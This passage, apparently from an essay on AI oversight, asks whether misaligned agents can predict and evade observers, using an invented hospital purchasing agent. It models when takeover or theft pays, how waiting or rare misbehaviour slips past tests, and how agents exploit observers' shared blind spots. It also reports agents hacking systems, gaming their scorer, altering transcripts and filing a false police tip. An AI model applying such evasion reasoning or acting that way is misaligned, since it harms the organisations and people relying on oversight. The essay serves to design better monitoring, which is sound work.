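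In the essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith adds that an AI may dislike what it would have to do to succeed, just as an employee who could steal $10 million may not want to lie. The AI may also be fairly content with behaving. This contentment is part of L in the rule above, since an AI that gets much of what it wants by behaving has more to lose. Carlsmith also notes that an AI able to take over the world very easily would have little reason to worry about failure. That would make d close to zero, so L would hardly matter.

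### An AI that expects to be replaced

An AI that expects its developer to replace it next month has less to lose. If L in the theft example falls from 20 units to 2, the highest risk worth taking rises from 4.8 percent to 33 percent.

A model in Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, shows how this affects a bid for control. The AI earns a reward r at every step, people shut it down with probability p at every step, and it values each step's reward at γ times that of the step before. Its two options are worth:

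carrying on: r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

successful takeover: γr / (1 − γ) − C

Here C is the reward lost by making the attempt. If γ is 0.99 and the chance of shutdown is 1 percent per step, carrying on is worth about 50r and a takeover with C = 0 is worth 99r. If the chance of shutdown is 10 percent, carrying on is worth about 9r.

Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. Suppose instead that detection would stop it and leave the AI with nothing. With C at zero, a takeover is then worth attempting if the detection probability is below 49 percent when the chance of shutdown is 1 percent, and below 91 percent when it is 10 percent. Human observers therefore deter the AI less when it thinks it is more likely to be shut down anyway.

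But an AI with little to lose may also have little chance of success. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers misaligned AIs that have at most about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future. For them, even a 91 percent threshold is too low. In Redwood's story, such an AI finds security weaknesses in its data centre but decides that exploiting them isn't worth the risk of getting caught. It mostly does its job, with occasional subtle sabotage. Redwood suggests making cooperation more attractive than sabotage by offering these AIs something they value in return for revealing their misalignment.

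If such an AI expected later models to share its aims, it might also accept replacement and leave the risky work to them. Redwood thinks it is hard to know how often successive misaligned models would have the same aims.

### An AI that can wait

In Saklakov's model, waiting never helps, because conditions stay the same while the risk of shutdown continues. A real agent might expect its chances to improve as it learns more about its colleagues. Suppose it has a 60 percent chance of success today and expects a 90 percent chance in a year, with a 5 percent chance that its developer replaces it first. Waiting gives it about an 86 percent chance of success (0.95 × 0.90). In the meantime, its colleagues would see only good behaviour, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

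The optimizer's curse applies to waiting too. If the agent compares the risk on 100 different days, it will tend to choose a day whose risk it has underestimated. Its colleagues may also leave or change their habits during the year, so some of what it has learned will be out of date.

An AI that can't tell tests from real use can't reliably save its misbehaviour for real use. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) models such an AI, which must misbehave at the same rate in both. If it faces 1,000 tests and gains nothing from honest work, its best rate is about one misbehaviour per 1,000 tasks. It then has a 37 percent chance of passing every test, after which it introduces ten security flaws on average. Uncertainty therefore makes this AI misbehave rarely but doesn't stop it. The formula also implies that the AI would never misbehave if it valued an honest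 task at more than about a thousandth of a harmful one. Even a small interest in honest work could therefore make a large difference, at least for an AI this calculating.

### Does uncertainty deter people?

*On ambiguity in perceptions of risk* (Loughran, Paternoster and colleagues, 2011) found that uncertainty about the chance of being caught, which criminologists call ambiguity, deterred people further from crime when they thought the risk was low but weakened deterrence when they thought it was high. The paper used hypothetical choices put to college students and data on adolescents who had committed serious crimes. Casey and Scholz had found the same pattern in a 1991 laboratory experiment on tax evasion, in which ambiguity made people more honest when the chance of being caught was around 10 percent and less honest when it was around 90 percent.

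In later work, uncertainty also had its largest effect at low risks. In *Ambiguity and legal compliance* (Barnum and Nagin, 2021), 1,147 American drivers watched videos of a car speeding on a highway. They estimated the chance of getting a ticket, rated how sure they were on a six-point scale, and said how likely they would be to drive that fast. When they put the chance of a ticket at 18 percent or less, each step towards "very unsure" lowered their stated chance of speeding by about 3.4 percentage points. At higher risks, the effect was only about 0.9 points. Barnum and Nagin describe this as a reversal, but in their figures the effect nearly disappears.

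They explain the pattern by supposing that each driver has a highest acceptable risk, comparable to G/(G + L). An unsure driver whose best guess is below that limit must consider that the true risk may be above it, while one whose best guess is above the limit can hope that the true risk is below it.

The evidence has weaknesses. Drivers only reported what they would do, and in a 2016 study, Justin Pickett and colleagues found no significant deterrent effect of ambiguity. It may also be hard to make people less sure. When drivers were told that police patrols had increased or decreased, they changed their estimates of the risk, but there was no consistent effect on how sure they were.

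Experience also tends to reduce uncertainty. People who drove more often were surer of their estimates. Schubert and Mulvey report in *On Deterrence* that young offenders raised their estimate of the risk by an average of about 5 percent after each arrest and lowered it when they got away with a crime. An AI that learned the same way might become bolder after each small theft that nobody noticed.

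### Would uncertainty deter an AI?

Part of the effect on people may come from a dislike of unknown odds, even when the average risk is the same. An AI that cared only about average results would not share this dislike, though today's language models seem to. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models could bet on an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls or on one with 50 balls in an unknown mix. Most of them almost always chose the known urn, a much stronger preference than people typically show. But the puzzle is famous, so the models may have learned the usual human answer.

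Models' answers to hypothetical questions can be a poor guide to their behaviour. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), GPT-5.6 never chose a shortcut in 200 written dilemmas, but it cheated on 86 percent of coding tasks that it could not complete honestly. The study also tested whether reminding models that cheating could be caught would deter them. The reminder cut Kimi K3's cheating from 95 to 43 percent but did not reduce cheating by DeepSeek and Qwen models.

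*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) found similar differences when models played games in which they could deceive and punish one another. Claude, GPT-4o and Grok never deceived when punishment was visible, but deceived 2.0 to 4.3 percent of the time when it was anonymous. Qwen deceived about 21 percent of the time either way. Neither study varied how unsure the models were about the risk, so the studies show only that models respond very differently to the prospect of punishment.

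An AI may also have more or less to lose from being caught than a person would. An agent that stops running when its task ends loses little if it is caught a week later, unless it cares about what happens after it stops. An AI with long-term aims could lose far more than an employee would, because its developer can retrain or withdraw every copy after catching one.

An AI that is unsure about its observers can also try to learn more about them before deciding whether to act. OpenAI's agents did this when they attacked Hugging Face partly to learn how their scorer worked. How much the hospital's agent would gain from learning more would depend on how close the decision was. It would gain little by studying the nurse before a bid for control that was worth making at almost any risk, but a great deal before a theft that was worth attempting only at a risk below 4.8 percent. However, the nurse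 might find its questions odd.

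## Can what nobody noticed be reconstructed later?

If the purchasing agent steals and nobody notices, the hospital will still have a record of an order, an invoice and a payment. The supplier has its own copy of the invoice, and the wards have received less than the hospital paid for. Somebody may put these facts together next month or in five years. Forensic reconstruction means working out what happened and who did it from such records and traces. To be safe from it, the agent must both escape notice at the time and leave no record that a later investigator could use.

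A later investigator has advantages that the nurse lacks. The nurse glances into the cupboard for a few seconds while thinking about a patient, but an investigator can spend weeks comparing the ward's stock counts with the supplier's invoices and the agent's transcript. The investigator also knows roughly what to look for, and people notice much more easily what they are looking for. The agent can study the nurse before it acts, but it can't study an auditor whom the hospital will hire in three years, or a test that nobody has invented yet.

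Delay helps the agent too. Organisations delete old files, and people leave. Memories fade, so an honest storekeeper asked about a delivery from six months ago may contradict the records. And an agent that could alter or destroy the records wouldn't need to predict the investigator.

### How people find things out afterwards

In a typical laboratory study of lying, people watch strangers and judge on the spot whether each one is telling the truth. They are right about 54 percent of the time, hardly better than guessing. In 2002, Hee Sun Park and colleagues instead asked college students to remember a lie they had discovered and explain how they found out. *In their own words* (Junger, Koning and colleagues, 2023) reports that only 14.9 percent had caught the lie when they heard it. About 60 percent found out more than a day later, and about 40 percent more than a week later. Other people's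 information exposed 32 percent of the lies, physical evidence 18 percent, and unprompted confessions 8 percent.

Later research mostly agrees. Sánchez, Masip and Herrero (2021), in *How people [try to] detect lies in everyday life*, cite a pooled analysis of four studies in which 82 percent of the clues people mentioned had nothing to do with how the liar behaved. One further study did not find this pattern. For ten weeks, their own participants filled in a survey whenever they thought they had caught a lie. Many of the lies came to light before the participant had suspected anything.

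These studies count only lies that somebody discovered, so they can't show how many stay hidden. A liar's manner may also matter more than the figures suggest, because it can make someone suspicious enough to look for evidence. Still, a liar can correctly predict what the listener will believe without predicting what a mutual friend will tell the listener later.

Olympic drug testing gives a better measure of how much a first test can miss. The International Olympic Committee (IOC) stores athletes' samples for years so that laboratories can retest them. By July 2016 it had retested 1,243 samples from the 2008 Games in Beijing and the 2012 Games in London, and 98 athletes had tested positive. The IOC had concentrated on medallists and on athletes who might compete again in 2016, so the rate among all competitors was probably different. The London retests, which ended in 2022, exposed 73 violations,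 compared with nine that officials found around the time of the Games.

Many of these athletes had taken old steroids such as stanozolol and Turinabol. They presumably stopped early enough to pass the tests of the day, which looked for breakdown products that leave the body fairly quickly. Chemists in Cologne and Moscow later identified others that stay in urine for weeks. One of the Moscow chemists, Grigory Rodchenkov, was also helping to run Russia's secret doping programme, and laboratories later caught Russian athletes with the method he had helped develop. The athletes may have predicted the tests of 2008 and 2012 correctly, but they had no way to prepare for the later method.

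For a 2016 study with Arturo Casadevall and Ferric Fang, the microbiologist Elisabeth Bik checked the images in 20,621 published biomedical papers by eye. In 782 papers, or 3.8 percent, an image had been reused or altered in a way that looked improper, and at least half of these showed signs of deliberate manipulation. The papers had appeared in 40 journals, whose editors and reviewers had presumably judged the science without comparing the images.

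Software has since made such searches more thorough. In 2023 the biologist Sholto David checked several hundred papers from one toxicology journal by eye and then with a commercial program. The program found almost all of the 63 suspect papers David had identified, plus 41 he had missed. Neither method would catch a scientist who invented results without reusing or altering an image.

Finding a problem also doesn't guarantee a response. When Bik and colleagues found duplicated images in 59 of 960 papers from *Molecular and Cellular Biology*, the journal corrected 41 papers, retracted 5 and took no action on 13.

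### Searching an AI's transcripts

An AI agent's transcript can record much more than a liar or an athlete leaves behind. On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its own transcripts for similar cases. It found signs of trouble the same day and stopped all its hacking tests. According to Fortune (2026), the review covered 141,006 test runs. Within a week, Anthropic had reported three incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems, the earliest in April.

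Anthropic therefore already had the evidence, some of it for about three months. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains why nobody had found it. The company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most tests, software only reviewed a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

The July search also missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the runs that might have had internet access, and the agent overlooked one batch, which contained this incident. Staff discovered the batch in August while assembling files for METR, which had agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

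Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. A person working full-time would need more than 75 years to read these at one minute each, so Claude reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

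Finding all four again is encouraging, but four is a small number. If a search has a probability s of catching any one such incident, and its successes are independent, the chance that it catches all four is:

s⁴

A search that misses half of all incidents would find all four only about 6 percent of the time, so Anthropic's search probably misses fewer than half. But a search that misses one in five would find all four about 41 percent of the time. Anthropic also knew about the four incidents when it designed the search, and they were fairly easy to find because the models had not tried to conceal what they did. The result is weaker evidence that the search would find incidents of a kind nobody has thought of, or incidents an AI has tried to hide.

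### A false tip in the spam folder

By October the review had extended to much less dramatic behaviour. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026), a Japanese technology press report, says Anthropic had started with hacking tests that were supposed to run offline, then moved on to tests that used real websites. In one of these, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18, it came to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a made-up sighting, leaving the name and contact details blank.

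No detective saw the tip, because the site had marked it as spam. Anthropic discovered the incident on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police on October 7, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police had not known about it until then. They checked the site's records and found the tip, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website*.

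Two organisations held records of the same act, but for more than two months neither record led to anything. The police had no reason to search their spam for something an AI had made up. Once Anthropic told them what to look for, their copy independently confirmed what Anthropic had found in its transcripts. To remove every trace, an AI would have needed access to both organisations' records. The hospital's agent would face a similar problem with its suppliers' accounts.

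The tip did little harm, and Haiku did not appear to be trying to deceive its developer. But the police called the two-month delay "unacceptable", and it could have mattered a great deal if the tip had reached a detective and led police to investigate the wrong person.

### Records that agents had altered

METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face is a harder test, because those agents had taken an interest in their own records. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. METR pointed out the limits of this selection, and on the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board. Some of these were also in the first set.

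The investigators reconstructed the events mainly by tracing messages on the board back to the agents that wrote and read them. The transcripts did not record when each action took place, so the team estimated the times and checked its method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. To find out how much was missing, the team picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection had written well over 95 percent of the relevant messages.

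However, most of those agents' transcripts were missing a small amount of activity, partly because the agents' computing environments sometimes reset and wiped recent records. METR estimates that it had a little over 90 percent of what agents did on the board that week. Some agents had also exchanged information elsewhere.

About 7 percent of the transcripts contained passages that agents had altered. All the alterations METR found were small experiments and easy to recognise. METR could not rule out subtler ones, since a successful alteration might leave no visible trace, and its automated search for tampering missed some cases it knew about from other evidence. METR doubts that agents tampered on a larger scale, mainly because it found no half-successful attempts, which agents would probably have left behind if they had learned to rewrite their records extensively.

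This argument seems reasonable for a crowd of agents that shared their methods openly on a message board, but it would be weaker for a single capable AI that worked out a method in private and used it once. METR also had some doubt about whether the board's messages were complete and unaltered. By July 19, before OpenAI copied the messages on July 20, agents had gained enough control of the system to make deleting or editing them relatively feasible. METR thinks the agents probably didn't do either, because it saw attempts to delete messages but no successes, and the agents had little reason to try.

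The other major weakness was the reliance on AI to read the transcripts. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so METR gave most of the work to AI programs running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The programs produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check. One program left a large amount of data out of a graph, and the investigators did not realise for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The programs also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. For example, one analysis did not make clear that an agent's plainly malicious act was malicious.

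GPT-5.6 Sol itself accounted for about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but was not confident that it would have detected them. Reconstruction would deter a misaligned AI much less if it expected a copy of itself to review its records.

The human investigators also misread the evidence. For some time they thought a word in the messages referred to a project phase, and they learned only on their third visit that it was part of an agent's name. METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the AI programs' mistakes. But no human team could have read so much in six days, even with a far larger budget than the roughly $400,000 in computing credit that METR used.

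### What has to go right

For a reconstruction to succeed, somebody must have kept the records, the AI must have been unable to spoil them, somebody must search them, and the searcher must read them correctly. As with detection at the time, the overall chance is a product:

P(reconstruction) = P(kept) × P(intact) × P(searched) × P(read correctly)

With probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, this comes to about 32 percent. But a search can be repeated, whereas the nurse's glance can't. In this example, each search has a 40 percent chance of covering the right records and reading them correctly (0.5 × 0.8). After five independent searches, the chance of success is:

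0.9 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.6⁵) ≈ 75 percent

It can never exceed 81 percent, however many searches there are, because a later search can't recover a lost record. The five searches also have to differ. If the same model reads the files each time and makes the same mistake, the last four add little.

Records therefore have a different kind of value from observers. An organisation that searches carelessly can search again later, perhaps with better tools, but only if it has kept its files. Laboratories could retest Beijing's samples in 2016 only because the IOC had paid to keep them frozen for eight years.

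For AI incidents, the evidence worth keeping includes the model itself. Anthropic learned a good deal about its incidents by restarting models from points in their transcripts and changing the evidence they were shown, which no investigator can do with a human suspect. METR couldn't do this with the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access either.

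Keeping records where a suspect can't reach them is harder when the suspect works inside the organisation. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, Russian officials secretly swapped some athletes' urine samples for clean ones. The swaps left marks on the supposedly tamper-proof bottles, which investigators later found, but they destroyed the original samples. The hospital would be in a similar position if its purchasing agent could edit the payment records. An investigator might be able to show that somebody had changed them, but not what they had contained before.

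Whether people read a record correctly depends partly on what they expect. In Anthropic's checks for flawed training tasks, human reviewers sometimes dismissed accurate warnings from the monitoring software as false alarms, so those tasks stayed in use longer. In July the company also took its models' talk of a simulation more or less at face value and changed its mind only after a longer investigation, though the transcripts were the same. A wrong first reading does less damage if the records are kept and someone else can read them.

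### When the answer comes too late

Reconstructing an act later can't undo it, so somebody has to notice in time to prevent permanent harm. If an AI used an unnoticed act to gain lasting control, the people who might have read the transcripts could no longer act on them. Lesser harms can be permanent too. The hospital could recover stolen money after a year, but it couldn't help a patient who had died because the right supplies never came.

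The prospect of a later investigation could still stop an AI from acting in the first place. Suppose the purchasing agent has a 3 percent chance of being caught at the time and a 32 percent chance of being found out from the records afterwards. Its total risk is:

1 − (0.97 × 0.68) ≈ 34 percent

That is far above the 4.8 percent limit at which the small theft in the previous section stopped being worthwhile. But the comparison assumes that being found out later would be as bad for the agent as being caught at once, which may not be true if the agent expects the hospital to replace it before then.

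The human evidence on deterrence is discouraging. In 2009 the IOC stripped Rashid Ramzi of his Beijing gold medal in the men's 1,500 metres after a retest. That gave athletes preparing for London a prominent warning that a clean result on the day might not be final, yet retests still caught 73 of them. Nobody knows how many others the warning deterred, so these cases show only that it did not deter everyone.

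OpenAI's agents expected a program to read their transcripts. This deterred them from submitting answers obtained by cheating, but it also led them to try to alter the transcripts. A developer that relies on the threat of later investigation therefore gives a misaligned AI more reason to tamper with the records, and has to protect them accordingly.

Reconstruction is more useful against behaviour that an AI repeats. If a review has a 10 percent chance of exposing each theft, independently of the rest, it has an 88 percent chance of exposing at least one of twenty (1 − 0.9²⁰). The first discovery also makes the others easier to find, because an accountant who has identified one false invoice can search for others like it. What the accountant learns may also apply to copies of the same model in other hospitals.

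How much harm a review prevents depends on how soon it happens. All four of Anthropic's incidents depended on an internet connection left open by mistake. The first was in January, and the next came no earlier than April. If Anthropic had searched its transcripts in February, it might have found the mistake in time to prevent the other three.

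## Do more, different or rotating observers help?

A later search of the records can't undo harm, so a hospital might prefer to have more people around who could notice what its purchasing agent does at the time. If observers notice things independently of one another, and observer i has a chance pᵢ of exposing a given action, the chance that at least one of them exposes it is:

1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

The symbol ∏ means multiplying the terms for all the observers. If each of the five people in the hospital example had a 10 percent chance of noticing, the chance that at least one would notice would be 41 percent (1 − 0.9⁵). With ten such people, it would be 65 percent. But people who do similar work tend to miss the same things, in which case the formula overestimates the group's chance.

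### Shared blind spots

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. They had separate teams write their own versions of the same program for systems such as aircraft controls and railway signals, then ran the versions side by side to guard against programming mistakes. They hoped that two versions would rarely fail on the same input.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this was too hopeful, even if the teams never speak to each other. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen team's program fails on input x. For any one input, two programs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Over all the inputs that might come up, the chance that both fail is:

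E[θ(X)²] = (E[θ(X)])² + Var(θ(X))

The first term on the right is the product of the two failure rates. The second is the variance in difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. When one program fails, the input was probably hard, so the other is more likely to have failed too.

Two programs can fail together much more often than they would if their failures were independent. In an invented example from *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a single program fails 0.58 percent of the time. With independent failures, two programs would fail together about 3 times in 100,000, but in the example they do so 370 times in 100,000.

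Littlewood and colleagues also describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Even so, groups of three versions that decided by majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, though some groups did worse than some single versions.

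The same reasoning applies to people, with an observer in place of the program and an AI's action in place of the input. Suppose each of five observers catches 20 percent of one half of the possible actions and none of the other half. Perhaps all five check payments, and the actions in the other half leave the payments looking normal. Each person's average is still 10 percent. The group catches 67 percent of the first half (1 − 0.8⁵) and none of the second, so it catches 34 percent of actions chosen at random.

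An AI that knows about the blind half will choose its actions from there, so its chance of being detected will be zero. Hiring a sixth person who checks payments raises the chance of detecting a random action from 34 to 37 percent but leaves the AI's chance at zero. If the hospital instead hires someone who catches 10 percent of the blind half and nothing else, the chance for random actions goes to 39 percent, a similar rise, but the AI now faces a 10 percent risk in the half that used to be safe.

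For actions chosen at random, the detection probability is an average over all of them. For an AI that knows its observers perfectly, it is the minimum:

min over x of [1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ(x))]

An observer can raise that minimum above zero only by seeing what all the others miss. So when an AI chooses its actions, differences between observers matter more than how many there are.

A real AI would be somewhere between these extremes. If it identified the blind half correctly 80 percent of the time, the original five people would catch it about 13 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.67). But a shared blind spot is easier to find than five separate ones, because an AI that has worked out what one accountant overlooks has probably worked out what the others overlook.

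### Choosing observers who differ

Littlewood and Miller extended the model to programs written by deliberately different methods, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). If methods A and B have average failure rates of Q_A and Q_B, the chance that both programs fail is:

Q_A × Q_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the two methods do badly on the same inputs. It is negative if one method does well where the other does badly, and the pair then does better than it would if failures were independent. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, reached the same conclusion for a model of hardware, so the result isn't limited to software.

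The table applies this to pairs of observers who each catch 10 percent of actions on average.

| What each observer catches | Random action | Action chosen by an AI that knows both observers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the same half | 18% | 0% |
| 10% of everything | 19% | 19% |
| 20% of opposite halves | 20% | 20% |

An organisation that judged these pairs by their record with ordinary mistakes would hardly see a difference between them.

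Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied the model to computer systems under deliberate attack. An attacker who must guess a separate password for each of several servers has to repeat the work, but can exploit a flaw common to all the servers with hardly any extra effort. Littlewood and Strigini recommend making each layer of defence strongest against whatever is most likely to get past the others. The best pair of intrusion detectors may therefore not be the two with the best individual scores. They also want testers to report results for each type of attack, because an average depends on the mix of attacks, which the attackers control. In the same way, an accountant's success rate with past frauds is of little use in predicting whether they would catch an AI that avoids whatever they usually notice.

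A new observer needs to be good at the job as well as different. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a pair made with one good method can beat a pair that combines it with a very different but much worse one. Diversity can also make detection worse when several people have to agree. Suppose three people each recognise wrongdoing in a different third of all possible actions. They catch everything if any one of them can raise the alarm, but nothing if two must agree. Three people who all recognised the same third would then do better, because they would at least catch wrongdoing in that third.

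However, letting any one person raise the alarm leads to more false alarms. If five people each independently query 2 percent of ordinary orders, nearly 10 percent of those orders will be queried at least once. A manager who has looked into hundreds of harmless queries may stop taking them seriously.

### People alongside AI

Human reviewers could catch errors that two AI monitors share. In *Wisdom from Diversity*, Abels and Lenaerts (2025) compared people and language models at judging whether news headlines were genuine. Some headlines were real, and in others the researchers had swapped the groups mentioned, such as men and women. They measured the similarity of judges' answers on a scale where 0 means two judges' errors are unrelated and a value close to 1 means they nearly always err on the same headlines. The average was 0.39 for people and 0.86 for models. This agrees with the norm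 studies described earlier, in which people's errors varied from person to person while models shared theirs.

Individual models were more accurate than individual people, at 61 percent compared with 55 percent. Majority voting raised accuracy to 65 percent for models and 61 percent for people. Groups that combined strong models with randomly chosen people did better than strong models alone. When the researchers picked the models at random too, the accuracy of small mixed groups fell between that of all-human and all-model groups, but larger mixed groups were more accurate than both.

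Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, found something similar with 171 neuroscientists and three Llama 2 models. The task was to tell the real summary of a study from one with altered results. Adding a person improved all seven teams of models, even though the people were less accurate on average. But the gap in accuracy was small, and the researchers had avoided the strongest models because a person might have nothing to add to a vastly superior one. Llama 2 is also very old now, so people may add much less to current models.

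In both studies, however, nobody chose the cases to exploit the judges' weaknesses. A misaligned AI would look for actions that the AI monitor always misses. A human reviewer who sometimes catches those actions could be worth having, even if they are worse than the monitor at almost everything else.

### Why five people can be worth no more than one

People's errors vary most when they judge separately, but colleagues often don't. Professional training also deliberately makes people's judgments more alike. An accountant and an auditor who learned the same standards will look for many of the same things, so adding the second helps less than the formula for independent observers predicts.

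A second checker may also defer to the first. Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. In a 2021 study of a children's hospital, Johanna Westbrook and colleagues observed 3,563 doses for which the rules required a double check. The second nurse checked independently in only 36 cases. In nearly all the others, the first nurse had shared information that could influence the second, such as the dose they had worked out. Among doses that required a double check, the researchers found no significant link between doing one and the number of errors. The explanations that AI agents attach to their work could sway human reviewers in the same way.

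Knowing that others are watching can also make people less likely to act. In the smoke experiment described earlier, people could see one another staying calm. In another experiment from 1968, John Darley and Bibb Latané removed that influence by putting students in separate rooms to talk over an intercom. The students then heard a recording of what seemed to be another student having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear, 85 percent went for help before the seizure ended. The share fell to 62 percent when they thought one other person could hear, and to 31 percent when they thought four others could.

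If five people each have a 31 percent chance of acting, independently of one another, at least one of them will act 84 percent of the time. That is no more often than one person who feels solely responsible would act.

This bystander effect isn't universal. Richard Philpot and colleagues examined security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander stepped in during 91 percent of them, and someone was more likely to do so when more people were present. But an odd order is easier to misread than a street fight, because it may have an innocent explanation that someone else knows. The hospital's problem therefore seems closer to the experiments, at least for staff who see the same orders. But the nurse and the supplier's clerk don't know of each other, so neither can leave the matter to the other.

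Observers who differ and speak up can still all fail if their reports go to the same recipient. If q is the chance that at least one report arrives and r is the chance that the recipient acts on it, the detection probability is q × r. If r is 50 percent, the detection probability cannot exceed 50 percent, however many observers the hospital adds. Sending the storekeeper's queries to a person instead of the agent would therefore help more than hiring a second storekeeper.

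### Bringing in somebody new

Another option is to replace the current observer. A newcomer has no informal agreement with the people or systems they watch, and an AI that has learned a predecessor's habits can't assume the newcomer shares them.

The economist Klaus Abbink tested the effect of rotation on collusion in a 2004 laboratory experiment in which some participants could bribe others, who played officials, in return for a favour. The deal was risky for both sides because neither could enforce it. When Abbink matched participants with new partners every round, bribes fell by roughly half compared with pairs who stayed together. An AI agent could benefit from a long relationship without bribing anyone, because a storekeeper who has found it helpful for a year may stop checking its answers.

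Something similar may happen in factory inspections. In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017) studied US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspections of medical device factories. According to *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, the data covered 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls over seven years. Inspection results predicted later recalls well only on an investigator's first visit to a factory. The risk of a recall was 21 percent higher after the same investigator's second visit and 57 percent higher after the third.

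The researchers estimated that rotating investigators would prevent about 100 recalls a year, a fifth of the total, for an extra $800,000 in travel. Siemsen suggests that factories relax their standards once managers know the investigator. Investigators may also look less carefully at a place they know. Rotation would help in either case, but only Siemsen's explanation involves managers predicting what the investigator will do.

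*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at suppliers in 66 countries. Audit teams reported fewer violations when a member had audited the same supplier before. They also reported fewer when the team had less experience or training. Experience and training therefore seem to help auditors find violations, but returning to the same supplier seems to make them more lenient or less observant. An organisation could rotate experienced auditors between sites instead of hiring beginners.

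Rotation can also change what people report before they leave. Andrew Hertzberg, José María Liberti and Daniel Paravisini (2010) studied a bank in Argentina that usually moved its loan officers to new borrowers after three years. As the move approached, the officers' ratings became more accurate and contained more bad news. An officer who kept quiet about a failing borrower would look bad if a successor found out. A storekeeper who had let several odd deliveries pass might likewise mention them before a replacement arrived.

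Compulsory leave brings in a new person temporarily. American bank regulators advise banks to make employees in sensitive jobs take at least two consecutive weeks off each year, because many frauds need constant attention from the person committing them. Jérôme Kerviel, whose hidden trades cost the French bank Société Générale €4.9 billion, took only four days off in 2007. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners has repeatedly found smaller and shorter frauds at organisations with compulsory leave or job rotation, but these organisations may also have better controls in other ways.

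The hospital could apply the same idea to the AI by switching the purchasing agent off for two weeks and giving the job to a person. That person would receive the storekeeper's queries and have to make sense of the agent's orders. This would work best if the agent couldn't predict the dates.

### What a newcomer doesn't know

The evidence on rotating financial auditors is less favourable. Italy has required listed companies to change their audit firm regularly since 1975. Mara Cameran and colleagues (2015) found that new firms spent 17 percent more hours than normal on their first audit, yet the quality of companies' reported earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than later. In the United States, Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy (2004) found that fraudulent accounts were more common in an auditor's first three years with a client, and found no sign that fraud became more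 common when auditors stayed for a long time. Companies in trouble may be more likely to change auditors, which could explain part of the American result. It can't easily explain the Italian result, because the law forced those changes.

Replacing one person may do less damage than replacing the whole audit firm, because the new person can draw on the firm's files and on colleagues who know the client. Chinese rules require the partner in charge of an audit to change but allow the firm to stay. Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang (2014) found that auditors there corrected companies' accounts more often in the departing partner's last year and the new partner's first.

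A hospital that replaces a long-serving storekeeper loses the unwritten knowledge that let them sense when a delivery was wrong. Newcomers can help because they ask about things that everyone else has stopped questioning. Clifford Stoll was on his second day in the job when he began looking for the missing 75 cents. But most newcomers can't tell which of the many things unfamiliar to them are unusual.

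Suppose a veteran storekeeper would catch 20 percent of thefts chosen at random, and a newcomer only 10 percent. An agent that has studied the veteran for a year might be able to pick thefts that the veteran would catch just 5 percent of the time. It can't yet do the same with the newcomer, who would still catch 10 percent. Replacing the veteran with the newcomer would therefore double the agent's risk of being caught, even though the newcomer is worse at the job. Keeping both would raise that risk to 14.5 percent (1 − 0.95 × 0.90), if their lapses are independent.

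How much rotation helps depends on how much the agent's forecast relied on knowing the veteran personally. Most of the accuracy of the digital twins described earlier came from knowledge of people in general. An agent that predicted its colleagues that way would lose little when one storekeeper replaced another with similar training. Rotation should help more against an agent that has learned from months of one person's messages and decisions, but the organization would have to keep rotating people as the agent learned about each replacement.

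Newcomers also tend to assume that what they find is normal. If the agent began diverting money in March, a storekeeper who starts in June may never have seen properly stocked shelves. If the newcomer and a veteran overlapped for a few weeks, the veteran could explain how much each ward used to receive, and the newcomer's questions might make the veteran wonder why that had changed.

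## Can oversight be made unpredictable on purpose?

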